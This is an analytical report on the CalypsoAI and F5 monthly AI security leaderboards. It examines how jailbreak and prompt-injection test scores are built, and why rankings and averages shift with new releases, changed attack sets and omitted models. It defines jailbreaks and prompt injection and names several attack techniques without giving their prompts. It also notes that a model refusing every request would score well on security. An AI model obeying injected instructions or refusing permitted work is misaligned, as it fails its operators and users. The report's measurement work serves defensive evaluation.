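# Monthly Security Leaderboards for AI Models: How Stable the Rankings Are and What New Releases Do to Them

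## How a monthly security ranking is made and what can move it

A monthly security leaderboard ranks AI models by how well they resist people who try to make them misbehave. The publisher attacks each model with a large collection of hostile prompts, turns the results into a score, and repeats the process the next month with new attacks and new models. Companies consult these rankings when they choose a model to build a product on. CalypsoAI, an AI security company, and F5, the application delivery and security company that acquired it, have published one long-running public leaderboard since February 2025. Some models on it have gained or lost dozens of points between two editions, and readers can't easily tell whether the model or the measurement changed.

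Most of the testing consists of jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model gives help it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something the model reads, such as a web page or email, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its operator. The simplest measure for either is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do what it should refuse. If 300 prompts out of 10,000 succeed, the rate is 3%.

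Where a model runs also matters. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, and run it on their own machines. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, runs on servers its provider controls, and outsiders can only send it requests. A downloaded copy stays the same, and F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026) points out that no government order can recall it. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) warns corporate security chiefs that providers can update the standing instructions, filters and safety controls around a hosted model without changing its public name.

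### From CalypsoAI to F5

CalypsoAI published the first edition of its leaderboard on 25 February 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it ranked a dozen models, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first at 96.25 out of 100 and a steep drop after third place, to 75.06 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March edition listed 14 models. In April the company cut the public table to the ten best scorers, saying that a leaderboard should spotlight the leaders. It kept testing the other models but reserved their results for customers. In May it added a second table for attacks by automated agents.

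F5 announced its purchase of CalypsoAI in September 2025, and by the end of that month F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* presented the ranking as F5's own. The CalypsoAI Security Index (CASI) became the Comprehensive AI Security Index, and the agent score, Agentic Warfare Resistance (AWR), became the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS). On 26 February 2026, F5 relaunched both leaderboards under its research arm, F5 Labs, and promised monthly updates and more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month (F5, 2026).

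The leaderboard's publisher has sold AI security products since the leaderboard began. CalypsoAI's *Redefining AI Security* (2025) announced the leaderboard and a paid attack-testing tool together, and F5 now sells such testing and filters to put around a model. A leaderboard that shows models repeatedly failing security tests is good advertising for these products. That doesn't make any particular score wrong, but it is a reason to want scores that outsiders can check.

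### One edition from start to finish

The first step is choosing which models to test. CalypsoAI and F5 both say they test the most popular models plus those their customers deploy, which leaves plenty of room for judgment. The choice also depends on access. CalypsoAI (2025) left Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the April edition because Google allowed only two requests a minute during the testing window. By July 2026 the list had grown to 55 models, 12 of them new to the test, though F5 charted only the top ten.

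The next step is to build the attack set, which CalypsoAI assigned to a team of AI agents for August 2025. The agents went through more than 3,000 online publications, identified 300 possible new lines of attack, and submitted 20 to human researchers for approval. They then wrote 10,000 prompts, testing variations to find what worked best against various models. If agents tune their prompts against the models then on the market, those models will tend to do worse on the new set than on the old one, even if they haven't changed. CalypsoAI attributed a 12.5% drop in average CASI to the August set, though a group of low-scoring new models joined the list in the same edition.

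The testers then send the prompts to the models, and the route they use affects the result. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that started its own index in December 2026, tests hosted models through their makers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally with no safety filter around them (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Hosted models can therefore score better because of their makers' filters, an advantage the open-weight models don't have. F5 does not specify the equivalent arrangements for CASI in its account of its method.

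The next step is to decide which answers count as failures. If all 55 models in the July 2026 run had faced 10,000 prompts each, the testers would have had 550,000 answers to mark (calculated), far too many to read. Testers usually give this work to a judge, another AI model that reads each answer and returns a verdict in a fixed format. *LLM as a Judge*, from another security vendor, Trend Micro, recommends using one because software can act on the verdicts without manual review. But a judge may mistake a vague or useless answer for a dangerous one, or miss real harm in an answer that opens with a polite refusal. A publisher who replaces a lenient judge with a strict one will lower every score on the board. F5 does not say in its method description who or what marks the answers.

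Finally, the publisher weights the verdicts, combines them into a score for each model, sorts the scores and posts the table. The sorting can go wrong. In the August 2026 table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), Claude Opus 5 is second with 94.68, above two models that scored more than 97. Anyone tracking ranks should re-sort the scores rather than copy the printed positions.

### What goes into CASI and ARS

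Unlike a plain attack success rate, CASI accounts for how much damage a successful attack could do (severity) and how sophisticated the attack had to be (complexity). It also includes what the publisher calls the defensive breaking point, which is the easiest way to break the model, judged partly by the computing resources an attacker needs.

In its March edition, CalypsoAI (2025) gave the example of two invented models that each fail against 30% of attacks. All the successful attacks on the weak model are plain-text requests. On the strong model, plain-text requests account for only 4 of the 30 percentage points, and complex attacks account for the other 26. The weak model gets a CASI of 56 and the strong one 84.

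If CASI were simply 100 minus a weighted sum of the two rates, those numbers would roughly imply that each percentage point of plain-text success lowers CASI by about 1.5 points and each point of complex success by about 0.4. A simple break would then count nearly four times as much as a complex one. The real formula is surely more complicated, since an "easiest route" does not behave like a sum. Still, the example shows that CASI can change even if the overall attack success rate doesn't, as long as the mix of simple and complex successes changes.

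ARS covers longer attacks, in which automated agents probe a system, learn from its replies and try again over many steps. It too has three parts:

- **Required sophistication:** the least ingenuity an attacker needs to break in.
- **Defensive endurance:** how long the system holds out under a sustained attack that adapts to it.
- **Counter-intelligence:** whether failed attempts leak something useful to the attacker, such as what kind of filter is in place.

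The exact weights and full prompt sets are not public for either score. F5 Labs shares the score data in a public repository, but describes the weighting there only in general terms, as reflecting how severe, repeatable and damaging a failure was. Outsiders can therefore compare scores from month to month but cannot recompute them. Other publishers measure different things. For example, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks safeguards by what it would cost an attacker to break them.

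A model can also have a high CASI for reasons a buyer would not welcome. A model that refused every request would resist every attack, so Artificial Analysis also tests whether models answer harmless requests and combines the two results. F5's description of CASI mentions no such test. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.52 in April 2025, below its predecessor's 94.3, CalypsoAI suggested that Anthropic's effort to reduce needless refusals might have introduced slight vulnerabilities. A less capable model can also score higher than a more capable one. In September 2025, GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, scored 86.44, while the full-sized model scored 82.34. CalypsoAI attributed this to small models often failing to follow the logic of an elaborate jailbreak, which makes the attack fail.

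### Why the attacks change

Using the same prompts every month would make rankings much easier to compare, but CalypsoAI argued against this in July 2025. Its agent tests included Crescendo, a multi-step attack that Microsoft had described in early 2024, and two of its own attacks, FRAME and Trolley, which it had added in May. Crescendo had shown a "significant and progressive drop" in effectiveness, while FRAME and Trolley still worked and outperformed it by a wide margin. CalypsoAI concluded that providers may be "teaching to the test", patching named, published attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Models patched this way would appear safer each month on a fixed, public set of attacks but remain nearly as vulnerable to new ones.

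The evidence for this conclusion is limited. CalypsoAI gave no success rates in its July notes, and FRAME and Trolley may be stronger attacks than Crescendo regardless of what the providers had patched. Crescendo's decline is better evidence, although newer models joined the tests in those months and could account for some of it. The general argument doesn't depend on this case, because developers read published attacks and train against them. CalypsoAI also promised to disclose the vulnerabilities it found to model providers and help fix them, so its own attacks should become less effective over time.

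Adding new attacks can lower a model's score even if the model has become better at resisting the old ones. In the same edition, CalypsoAI (2025) announced that scores had dropped in July after it added a technique called Style Injection, "despite improved resilience to known threats". Each edition from June to October 2025 introduced at least one newly named attack, so this was possible in each of them. CalypsoAI also said that it would revise the scoring formula from time to time, and asked readers to cite the version number with any figure.

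### Four causes of change

A model's score can change because the model changed, because the test changed, or because of noise. The test includes everything on the publisher's side, including the prompts, the scoring weights, the judge and how the testers access the model. Noise arises because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time and because judges are inconsistent. It matters most when scores are close, as on a late-2026 board in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, where sixth and seventh place are 0.01 points apart.

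Leaving noise aside, one can split a change in score exactly. Write S(model, test) for the score that a given version of a model gets on a given month's test. Then:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, new) − S(old, new)] + [S(old, new) − S(old, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of the change in the model, and the second is the effect of the change in the test. Both contain S(old, new), the score of last month's model on this month's test, which leaderboards do not normally publish. For an open-weight model, the old and new versions are the same file, so the first bracket is zero. The provider of a hosted model, however, may have replaced the old version before anyone could run the new test on it.

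Ranks and averages can also move for a fourth reason, a change in the list of models. In this invented example, a publisher shows its top five models in two successive months, and no model's score changes.

| Place | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A, 90 | Model A, 90 |
| 2 | Model B, 84 | Model F (new), 88 |
| 3 | Model C, 78 | Model B, 84 |
| 4 | Model D, 70 | Model G (new), 81 |
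| 5 | Model E, 60 | Model C, 78 |

Model C still scores 78 points but has fallen from third place to fifth. A matched comparison, which uses only the models present in both months (A, B and C), shows no change in the average score. The average for the whole table rose from 76.4 to 84.2, which could be mistaken for progress across the industry.

In real editions, these causes act together, as the first two CASI tables show. Eleven models appear in both February and March 2025, and all of them lost points, from 1.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 54.03 for GPT-3.5 Turbo (calculated from F5 Labs' archive). Phi-4 dropped from second place to fourth because Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose score fell by less, passed it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet joined the list above it. DeepSeek's open-weight R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 2.72 points but rose from sixth to fifth because two models above it lost more.

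A change in the test is the most likely cause of the general fall in scores. Four of the eleven models were open-weight, so their parameters do not change by themselves, yet they lost between 2.72 and 21.35 points. The spread of scores also suggests that the test changed. Seven models that scored between 72.76 and 74.79 in February scored between 18.73 and 71.70 in March. It is unlikely that OpenAI and Google both badly weakened the defences of several older models in the same few weeks. A harsher attack set or a new scoring formula would explain the drop far more easily, though the published tables don't show which it was.

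## Summer 2025: how new models moved the average score

CalypsoAI reported falls in the average CASI score of about 4% in April 2025 and 6% in May, and concluded that developers were "favouring performance over security". In June, under the heading "A Welcome Reversal", it reported a rise of about 7% across the models it tracked and hoped that providers had begun to care more about security. In July it said scores were dropping again. In August it reported a fall of 12.5%, which it attributed to attacks written by its AI agents.

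An average over a changing list of models is a poor basis for these conclusions. The table below lists every model that appeared in the published top ten between May and August, with scores from the F5 Labs archive. A dash means the model was not in that month's published table.

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 95.12 | 95.36 | 94.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.88 | 93.27 | 92.67 | 92.71 |
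| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.11 | 87.24 | 85.73 | row missing |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.47 | 85.69 | 84.65 | 82.72 |
| Phi-4 | 82.47 | 81.44 | 80.83 | 77.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69.84 | 73.96 | 72.98 | 67.20 |
| GPT-4o | 67.85 | 68.13 | 68.59 | 65.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65.06 | 64.65 | 66.13 | 59.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 58.61 | 64.26 | 58.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 60.82 | 61.56 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | – | – | – | 58.77 |
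| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.08 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.05 | – | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.45 | – | – | – |
| **Mean (calculated)** | 71.93 | 76.89 | 77.28 | 73.90 to 74.90 |

### June: three models replace three others

The mean score of the top ten rose 6.9%, from 71.93 in May to 76.89 in June, close to the 7% that CalypsoAI announced. But five of the seven models that appear in both tables lost points, and the seven fell by an average of 0.19 points (calculated).

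The average rose because three of the ten models were replaced. Anthropic's new Claude 4 Sonnet and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba entered the table, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick left it. The scores of the three added models total 214.55, compared with 163.58 for the three they replaced. Spread over ten places, the difference of 50.97 raises the mean by 5.10 points. The seven continuing models lost a combined 1.30 points, which lowers the mean by 0.13, so the net increase is 4.97 points.

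Claude 4 Sonnet accounts for most of this rise in the average score. If Anthropic had released it a month later, a model scoring 58.61 or less would have taken last place in the table, and the mean would have risen by at most 1.8%, to 73.24.

The June table gives some support to CalypsoAI's hope, but only for two providers. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.88 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same edition. Alibaba's earlier QwQ model scored only 22.76 in April, according to F5 Labs, so the two Qwen3 models were probably a large improvement, though the attacks had changed in between. Comparing a new release with its predecessor gives much better evidence of a provider's priorities than the average score does. Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose models were replaced by the new releases, had no new models in the June table.

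### Splitting a change in an average

The June arithmetic works for any two editions, including ones of different lengths. Let C₁ and C₂ be the continuing models' average score in the old and new editions, E₂ the average of the models that entered, and L₁ the average of the models that left. Let p be the share of the new table that entered and q the share of the old table that left. Then:

new mean − old mean = (C₂ − C₁) + p(E₂ − C₂) + q(C₁ − L₁)

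The formula is the difference between the new mean, C₂ + p(E₂ − C₂), and the old mean, C₁ − q(C₁ − L₁).

Economists use the same split to find out why an industry's productivity has changed. Melitz and Polanec (2015) derived it in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* for firms that open, survive and close. They weight each firm by its market share, which adds a term for shifts in share among the survivors. A leaderboard average weights every model equally, so that term disappears.

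For June, the continuing models contribute −0.19, the entering models −2.30 and the leaving models +7.46 (calculated). The entering models averaged 71.52, less than the continuing models' 79.20, so adding them without removing any models would have lowered the mean. Removing three models that averaged 54.53 raised it by far more.

In a top ten, however, no model can enter unless another leaves, so it makes more sense to treat each entry and exit as a swap. With p equal to q, the formula becomes:

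new mean − old mean = (1 − p)(C₂ − C₁) + p(E₂ − L₁)

This gives the same −0.13 and +5.10 as before. The continuing models' part is −0.13 here but −0.19 in the longer formula because these models fill only seven of the ten places.

The longer formula is still useful for judging newcomers, because it compares them with the continuing models in the same edition. Melitz and Polanec criticise older methods that measure entrants and leavers against a single common level, such as the previous period's average. Suppose a harsher attack set lowers every model's score by 5 points, and a newcomer is as secure as the typical continuing model. Measured against last month's average, the newcomer would look 5 points worse than its rivals. It has only faced the new test, so only scores from that test are a fair comparison. In data on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, Melitz and Polanec found that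 the choice of method changed the measured contributions by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth.

Wage statistics were misleading in the same way during the Covid-19 pandemic. Crust, Daly and Hobijn (2020), in *The Illusion of Wage Growth*, give the example of a restaurant owner who pays herself $75,000 and two servers $27,000 each. When she lays off the servers, average pay at the restaurant rises from $43,000 to $75,000, although nobody has had a raise. In the United States, median weekly earnings of full-time workers were 10.4% higher in the second quarter of 2020 than a year before. Crust and colleagues expose the distortion by comparing this official figure with one for people who had kept full-time jobs throughout, whose earnings growth was almost 8 percentage points lower and had slowed since the end of 2019. A matched comparison, limited to models tested in both months,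 exposes the same distortion in a leaderboard's average score.

### The link with Simpson's paradox

June's result, in which the average score rose across the whole table but fell among the models in both editions, resembles Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines this as an association in a population that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into groups. Early in the pandemic, for example, a larger share of recorded Covid-19 cases ended in death in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. This is possible because a national rate is a weighted average of the rates for each age group, and the two countries had different weights. Italy's cases must have been more concentrated at the ages where the disease is more deadly.

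On a leaderboard, the two editions correspond to the two countries, and the models correspond to the age groups. Each model in the top ten has a weight of one tenth, and every other model has a weight of zero. The comparison is imperfect because Italy and China both had patients of every age, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet has a June score but no May score. Two of the seven continuing models scored higher in June, so the reversal holds for the average of the seven but not for each model.

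The paradox cannot occur if the mix of groups is the same on both sides, as in a matched comparison. In July 2025, CalypsoAI's table happened to meet this condition without adjustment.

### July: the same ten models

In its July notes, CalypsoAI revised its account of June, saying that the release of Claude 4 Sonnet had "skewed scores and kept them from dropping". That agrees with the June calculation. CalypsoAI also said that its new attack technique, Style Injection, "continues to show drops in all models", and it headlined its press release "AI Model Security Scores Drop".

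The same ten models made up the top ten in June and July, so only changes in their scores could move the mean. It rose by 0.38 points, to 77.28 (calculated). Much of the increase came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gained 5.65 points; the other nine models lost an average of 0.20, and the median change was −0.18. Five scores rose and five fell, so a claim that "all models" moved in the same direction is wrong for these ten. Overall, their scores changed little.

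It is also odd that a harder test should raise anyone's score. The four lowest-scoring models in June all gained points in July, and three of them were open-weight. In fact, the largest gain among continuing models went to an open-weight model three editions running:

- **May:** Llama 3.1 405B, up 4.33 points.
- **June:** DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, up 4.12 points.
- **July:** Qwen3-30B-A3B, up 5.65 points.

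A downloaded copy of a model doesn't get more secure by itself, so unless CalypsoAI tested a different release under the same name, these gains came from its testing or from noise. In June, CalypsoAI reported that "DeepSeek R1" had gained over 4 points after an update, and interpreted this as a successful security patch. The only DeepSeek model in both the May and June tables is the distilled one, a smaller model trained on R1's answers. If CalypsoAI meant that model, a patch would have required a new file. It may instead have meant the full R1, which was in neither table. The seven models in both tables lost 0.19 points on average in June, but without the distilled model, the other six lost 0.90.

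The tables' "Cost of Security" column, which relates a model's running cost to its CASI, may offer a clue to the July gains. For the three open-weight models whose scores rose, this figure increased six- to fifteenfold from June to July. CalypsoAI may have started accessing them through a different hosting service, whose settings or filters could affect the scores, or it may just have used a new price list. The column is erratic (GPT-4o's figure nearly quadrupled the following month), so this is only weak evidence.

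### August: a 12.5% drop

CalypsoAI described the 12.5% fall in several ways. In its notes, it reported a drop in average scores across all models tested. In its press release of 1 August, CalypsoAI (2025) compared the new results for more than 50 models both with "human-driven testing" and with scores from a month earlier. A few days later, CalypsoAI wrote in *Beyond Human Hackers* (2025) that "every leading AI model suffered a 12.5% drop".

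New models can affect a drop in the average, which compares one list with another, but not an average drop, which compares each model with its own earlier score. The last claim, that every leading model fell by 12.5%, is false. Claude 4 Sonnet lost 0.79 points, less than 1% of its score, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 0.04 points.

Eight models have scores in both the July and August tables, and their scores fell by an average of 3.50 points, or 4.5% (calculated). The archived August table has only nine rows because third place is missing. The press release shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet held that place, so its score must lie between those in fourth and second place, 82.72 and 92.71. With that range included, the average fall for the nine continuing models was between 2.3 and 3.4 points. Comparing the average of the nine surviving rows with the average of July's ten gives a drop of 5.6%, which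 is larger than the true fall in the top ten because the missing row had a high score.

The new attacks probably lowered scores. Scores fell for seven of the eight models, including all four open-weight ones, which lost between 3.21 and 6.79 points. There was no similar drop in June or July. But the fall among these models is only about a third of the 12.5% that CalypsoAI reported.

Some of the remainder may come from new models with very low scores. CalypsoAI reported 3.32 for xAI's Grok 4, the lowest score it had recorded until then, although Grok 4 scored 76.06 in the October table. Three new Mistral models averaged 13.36. The August notes also list Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, at 32.06, and Upstage's Solar Pro 2, at 51.34. These six models average 21.13 (calculated).

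CalypsoAI did not publish the average for its full list, but a hypothetical example shows how much six such models could lower it. Suppose it tested 50 models in August, and the 44 continuing ones had averaged 50 points in July. Even if none of the 44 scores changed, adding the six newcomers would lower the average by 3.5 points, or 6.9%. For the overall average to fall by 12.5%, the continuing models' average would need to fall by only 6.3%. The newcomers alone would lower the overall average by 5.7% if the continuing models had averaged 40 points, or by 7.8% if they had averaged 60.

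It is unclear whether CalypsoAI counted the new models in its average. It wrote in its notes that they made the average scores "even more impressive", which suggests that it did. If it left them out, the continuing models' average score really did fall by 12.5%, and the new attacks explain more of the drop.

### Why the top ten cannot settle the matter

A 12.5% loss across the continuing models is quite possible, because CalypsoAI's averages covered many models outside the top ten, and weaker models seem to have lost more in August. Claude 4 Sonnet, at the top of the table, lost 0.8% of its score, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, near the bottom, lost 10.3% and 9.2%. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, outside the top ten, fell about 5 points to 50.97 despite an update, and models ranked below it may have lost more.

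A top ten also omits the models that fall out of it. Qwen3-14B scored 61.56 in July but was missing in August, when the tenth-place model scored 58.33. If CalypsoAI retested Qwen3-14B, its score fell by at least 3.23 points, but the matched comparison leaves it out. In April, CalypsoAI did give the new score of a model that had just left the top ten. Llama 3.3 70B had dropped from 55.57 to 50.86, a bigger loss than that of any model that stayed. A matched comparison of two top tens therefore tends to make the continuing models look better than they did on the full list.

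The earlier announcements are another reason for caution. The table below compares CalypsoAI's statements with the published top tens, starting with the first ten of March's 14 models. The figures in the last two columns are calculated.

| Edition (2025) | Change CalypsoAI reported | Top-ten mean | Continuing models, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | about −4% | +3.8% | −0.92 points |
| May | about −6% | −0.9% | +0.24 points |
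| June | about +7% | +6.9% | −0.19 points |
| July | "drops in all models" | +0.5% | +0.38 points |
| August | −12.5% | −3.1% to −4.4% | −2.3 to −3.4 points |

The reported change matches the top-ten mean only in June, and that could be a coincidence. If CalypsoAI was averaging a much longer list, the three newcomers in the top ten cannot explain the whole 7%. In a list of 40 models averaging 50 points, one newcomer at 95.12 would raise the average by only about 2%. But CalypsoAI blamed Claude 4 Sonnet for skewing the June scores, which is much more plausible if the list had ten models than if it had 40. The full monthly results would show which models were averaged, but CalypsoAI reserved them for customers.

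The last two columns have opposite signs in April, May and June. May's reversal depends on Llama 3.1 405B, without which the continuing models would have fallen too. Such reversals are supposed to be unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which Simpson's paradox appears in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables.

A new model enters the top ten only by beating the tenth-best score, and it displaces the weakest model in the table. If every tested model kept the same score and stayed in testing, new releases could raise the top-ten mean but never lower it. Withdrawals can lower it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 63.89 in April and was missing in May, after Google had apparently deprecated it. The best of May's three entrants scored only 57.08, and the top-ten mean fell.

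F5, which now publishes the leaderboard, has become more cautious about averages. In July 2026, when the new models' scores ranged from the low twenties to 93.08, F5 called placement "a more useful lens than any single average". Placement shows where each new model ranks among current models, but it also changes when other models enter or leave the leaderboard. It therefore cannot replace a matched comparison, which a publisher could repeat each month and link into a longer series.

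## Which models and scores the monthly tables leave out

About a third of the models in the CASI top ten change from one edition to the next, which leaves fewer for a matched comparison. About half of the models that disappear would have stayed in the table on their last score, so better-scoring models don't appear to have pushed them out.

### Turnover in the top ten

The table below shows the turnover in each edition from October 2025 to August 2026, calculated from F5 Labs' archive. Each edition lists ten models. The last column counts the models that dropped out even though their previous score was higher than the new table's tenth-place score. The March row shows changes since January because the archive has the wrong table for February.

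| Edition | Newcomers | Tenth-place CASI | Departing models that had last scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2 | 76.06 | 0 |
| November 2025 | 4 | 72.60 | 4 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 76.20 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 1 | 81.23 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 85.82 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 74.07 | 7 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 87.11 | 1 |
| June 2026 | 3 | 64.33 | 3 |
| July 2026 | 4 | 73.80 | 2 |
| August 2026 | 4 | 89.79 | 0 |
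| **Total** | **33** | | **17** |

On average, 3.3 of the ten models in a monthly table were newcomers. No model in the August 2025 table appears in the August 2026 table. Of the ten models listed in November 2025, only Claude Haiku 4.5 was still listed the following August. A matched comparison of March and April 2026 can include only three models, all of them Anthropic's.

Some newcomers to the table are returning models. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120b entered it four times, in September and November 2025 and in April and June 2026, and dropped out after one edition each time. GPT-5 Nano appeared in every table from September 2025 to March 2026 (leaving aside February), then was absent in April and June but present in May and July. It scored 87.20 in March and 88.24 in May, so it would very probably have made the April table, where the tenth-place score was only 74.07.

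The last column is a rough guide, because a model's score can fall between tests. xAI's Grok 4.20 left the table in May after scoring 89.61 in April, and F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) gives its May score as 68.64, well below tenth place. June's three departures are harder to explain by falling scores. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Nano would each have had to lose at least 23.91 points to miss the table, and none of the models that stayed lost more than 17.72. August's count is probably too low, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.67 in July, only 0.12 below August's tenth place, and all six continuing models gained at least 4.54 points.

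On 23 November 2026, F5 Labs showed a top ten led by Claude Sonnet 5 at 98.00. Only Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 remained from August, and one of the other eight, GPT-5.4, had last appeared in May. By 4 December, the top five on F5 Labs' front page were Claude Haiku 5.5 (94.90), Claude Opus 5 (94.65), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (94.08), GPT-5.6 Terra (93.82) and Claude Fable 5.2 (93.34). Sonnet 5 was missing, so either it had lost more than 4.66 points or F5 had stopped listing it. The three models that appear on both dates all gained points, so a harder test is not an obvious explanation for Sonnet 5's absence.

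### High scores missing from the table

The only inclusion rule in the archive dates from April 2025, when CalypsoAI wrote that only models with the ten best CASI scores would appear. In its November 2025 notes, F5 Labs (2025) said that models enter and leave the leaderboard because of their scores and because providers launch or retire models. In May and July 2026, it said that models may disappear from its chart because only the top ten are shown.

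Claude Sonnet 4.5 was missing from both the April and May 2026 tables. According to F5 Labs, it scored 98.43 in April, higher than the published leader, Claude Haiku 4.5, with 98.30. In May, it scored 98.15 and should have been second. Retirement cannot explain its absence, since F5 was still testing it.

The April table also left out GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, although F5 Labs put both in the "mid-to-high 80s" in that month's notes. Ninth place went to GPT-OSS 120b with 75.78 and tenth to NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Nano with 74.07. Including Sonnet 4.5 and the two GPT-5 models would have pushed both out of the top ten. The May table left out GPT-5.2. F5 wrote that month that GPT-5.4's score of 95 was two points higher than GPT-5.2's, and a score of about 93 would have put GPT-5.2 around fifth.

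The omissions also distort the table's average. From March to April, the top-ten mean fell from 93.11 to 89.25, although all three continuing models gained points (calculated). If the table always listed the ten highest-scoring models, the mean could fall only if some of the seven departing models had lost points or were no longer tested. At least one of them, Sonnet 4.5, was still tested, and its score rose from 96.45 to 98.43.

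F5 may have been showing only the newest model in each product line. That would explain all seven of April's departures. Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 made way for Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.5 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.4 Nano replaced GPT-5 Nano. Later editions mostly fit as well:

- **June:** Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4.
- **July:** Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4.6.
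- **August:** Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Terra replaced GPT-5.5.

But F5 did not apply such a rule consistently. The March table listed four generations of Sonnet, the May and July tables included both GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.4 Nano, and the November table had both Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

Showing only current models would suit buyers starting a new project, but it doesn't help companies already running an older model, because they can't tell whether their model has become less secure or just has a successor. A company using Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026 could have concluded from the table that its model now scored below 74.07, when it had the highest score F5 reported that month.

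The rule also makes it harder to judge a provider. OpenAI's full-sized model in May, GPT-5.4, scored 95.42, while the one in June, GPT-5.5, scored 65.35 on a different test. F5 did not include GPT-5.4's score in the June table, which would have helped to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new test.

The agent leaderboard has similar gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 led the ARS table in March 2026 with 98.05, was absent from April to July, and returned in August in third place with 88.71. Its March score would have put it first in April, May and June. Claude Sonnet 5 led in July with 98.26 but was absent in August. Only three of July's ten models appear in August's ARS table. The other seven models in the August table include Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Phi-4, all of which F5 had listed before, so F5 clearly wasn't applying a rule that favours the newest models.

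### From 55 models to 31

The list from which F5 picks the top ten has changed too. F5's July 2026 run covered 55 models. F5 Labs' August notes, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), report that sixteen models joined but give ranks out of only 31. If those 31 include all sixteen, at most fifteen came from the July run and at least 40 of July's models were left out (calculated). F5 does not explain the smaller number; it may have tested fewer models or ranked only some of those it tested.

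The monthly tables seem to leave out weak models in particular. The lowest score in August was 45.20, for xAI's Grok 4.5. In May, F5 had tested two very small open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 1.44 and 1.28. Downloaded copies of these models would not have gained the more than 40 points needed to reach 45.20 on their own, so F5 almost certainly left them out of the August ranking.

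This affects how good a given rank looks. In August, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 (sold under the Z.ai name) placed 24th of 31 on CASI, and F5 described it and two DeepSeek models as being in the bottom third. If F5 had also ranked 24 weaker models, GLM-5.2 would have placed 24th of 55, in the upper half, with the same score. A rank therefore means little unless readers know how many models were ranked and have some idea of which ones.

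The published top ten leaves out most of what happens in the pool. No Google model has appeared in an archived CASI top ten since May 2025, and F5 gave Gemini 3 Pro's March 2026 score of 64.44 only in its notes. Those notes are selective and usually cover new releases and striking changes, such as Grok 4.3's rise from 16.25 in July to 70.28 in August, which took place entirely outside the top ten.

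The selection policy in F5 Labs' *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* doesn't fix which models are tested, because the models that are popular or that customers deploy can change from month to month. F5 doesn't publish a list of the models it tested for each edition, so outsiders can't tell whether a model missing from the top ten scored too low, had a successor, or wasn't tested.

### Old scores in new tables

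Microsoft's Phi-4 had an ARS of 87.34 in all twelve monthly editions from July 2025 to June 2026. Phi-4 is open-weight, so the model could have stayed the same, but the attacks were supposed to change. F5 must have been reprinting an old result, because its agents pursue five malicious goals and adapt as they go, and twelve runs would almost never produce the same score to two decimal places.

Many other ARS scores were also old. From December 2025 to May 2026, a model appears in two successive ARS tables 45 times, and its score is identical every time (calculated). Over the same months, excluding the faulty February table, there are 34 such cases for CASI, and the score changed in all of them, so F5 was evidently retesting models for CASI each month.

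Some models were retested. ARS scores changed for seven of the nine models that stayed in the table in October 2025, three of seven in June 2026, and all six that July. Reprinting began before F5 took over. All ten scores in CalypsoAI's August 2025 ARS table match those from July.

These reprints are easy to miss because F5's relaunch announcement in February 2026 presented both rankings as updated every month. The same month, F5 Labs (2026) reported that a new attack, Invasive Context Engineering, now counted towards both scores. Yet all ten ARS scores in the February table are the same as in January, and the eight that remained in March did not change either. The new attack may have affected the scores of models that F5 tested for the first time, but it did not affect these.

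As a result, a single ARS table can rank models that faced different tests. In March 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was third with 94.57, a score first published in November, and the new Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fourth with 94.33. If the attacks had become harder between the two tests, Sonnet 4.6 might have been the more secure model. Retesting Haiku 4.5 would have shown which was ahead.

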